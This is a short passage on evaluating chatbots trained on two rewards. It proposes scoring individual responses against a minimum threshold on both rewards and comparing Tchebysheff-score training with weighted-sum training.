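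For a chatbot, a test on individual responses may be more useful than one on averages. Researchers could sample many responses to each prompt and measure the percentage that reach a minimum level on both rewards. With a minimum of 0.3 in the lock example, always giving C would score 100%, while an even mixture of A and B would score 0% despite its higher averages. Researchers could then compare a model trained on a smooth Tchebysheff score for each response with one trained on a weighted sum, to see whether users receive more compromises like C.
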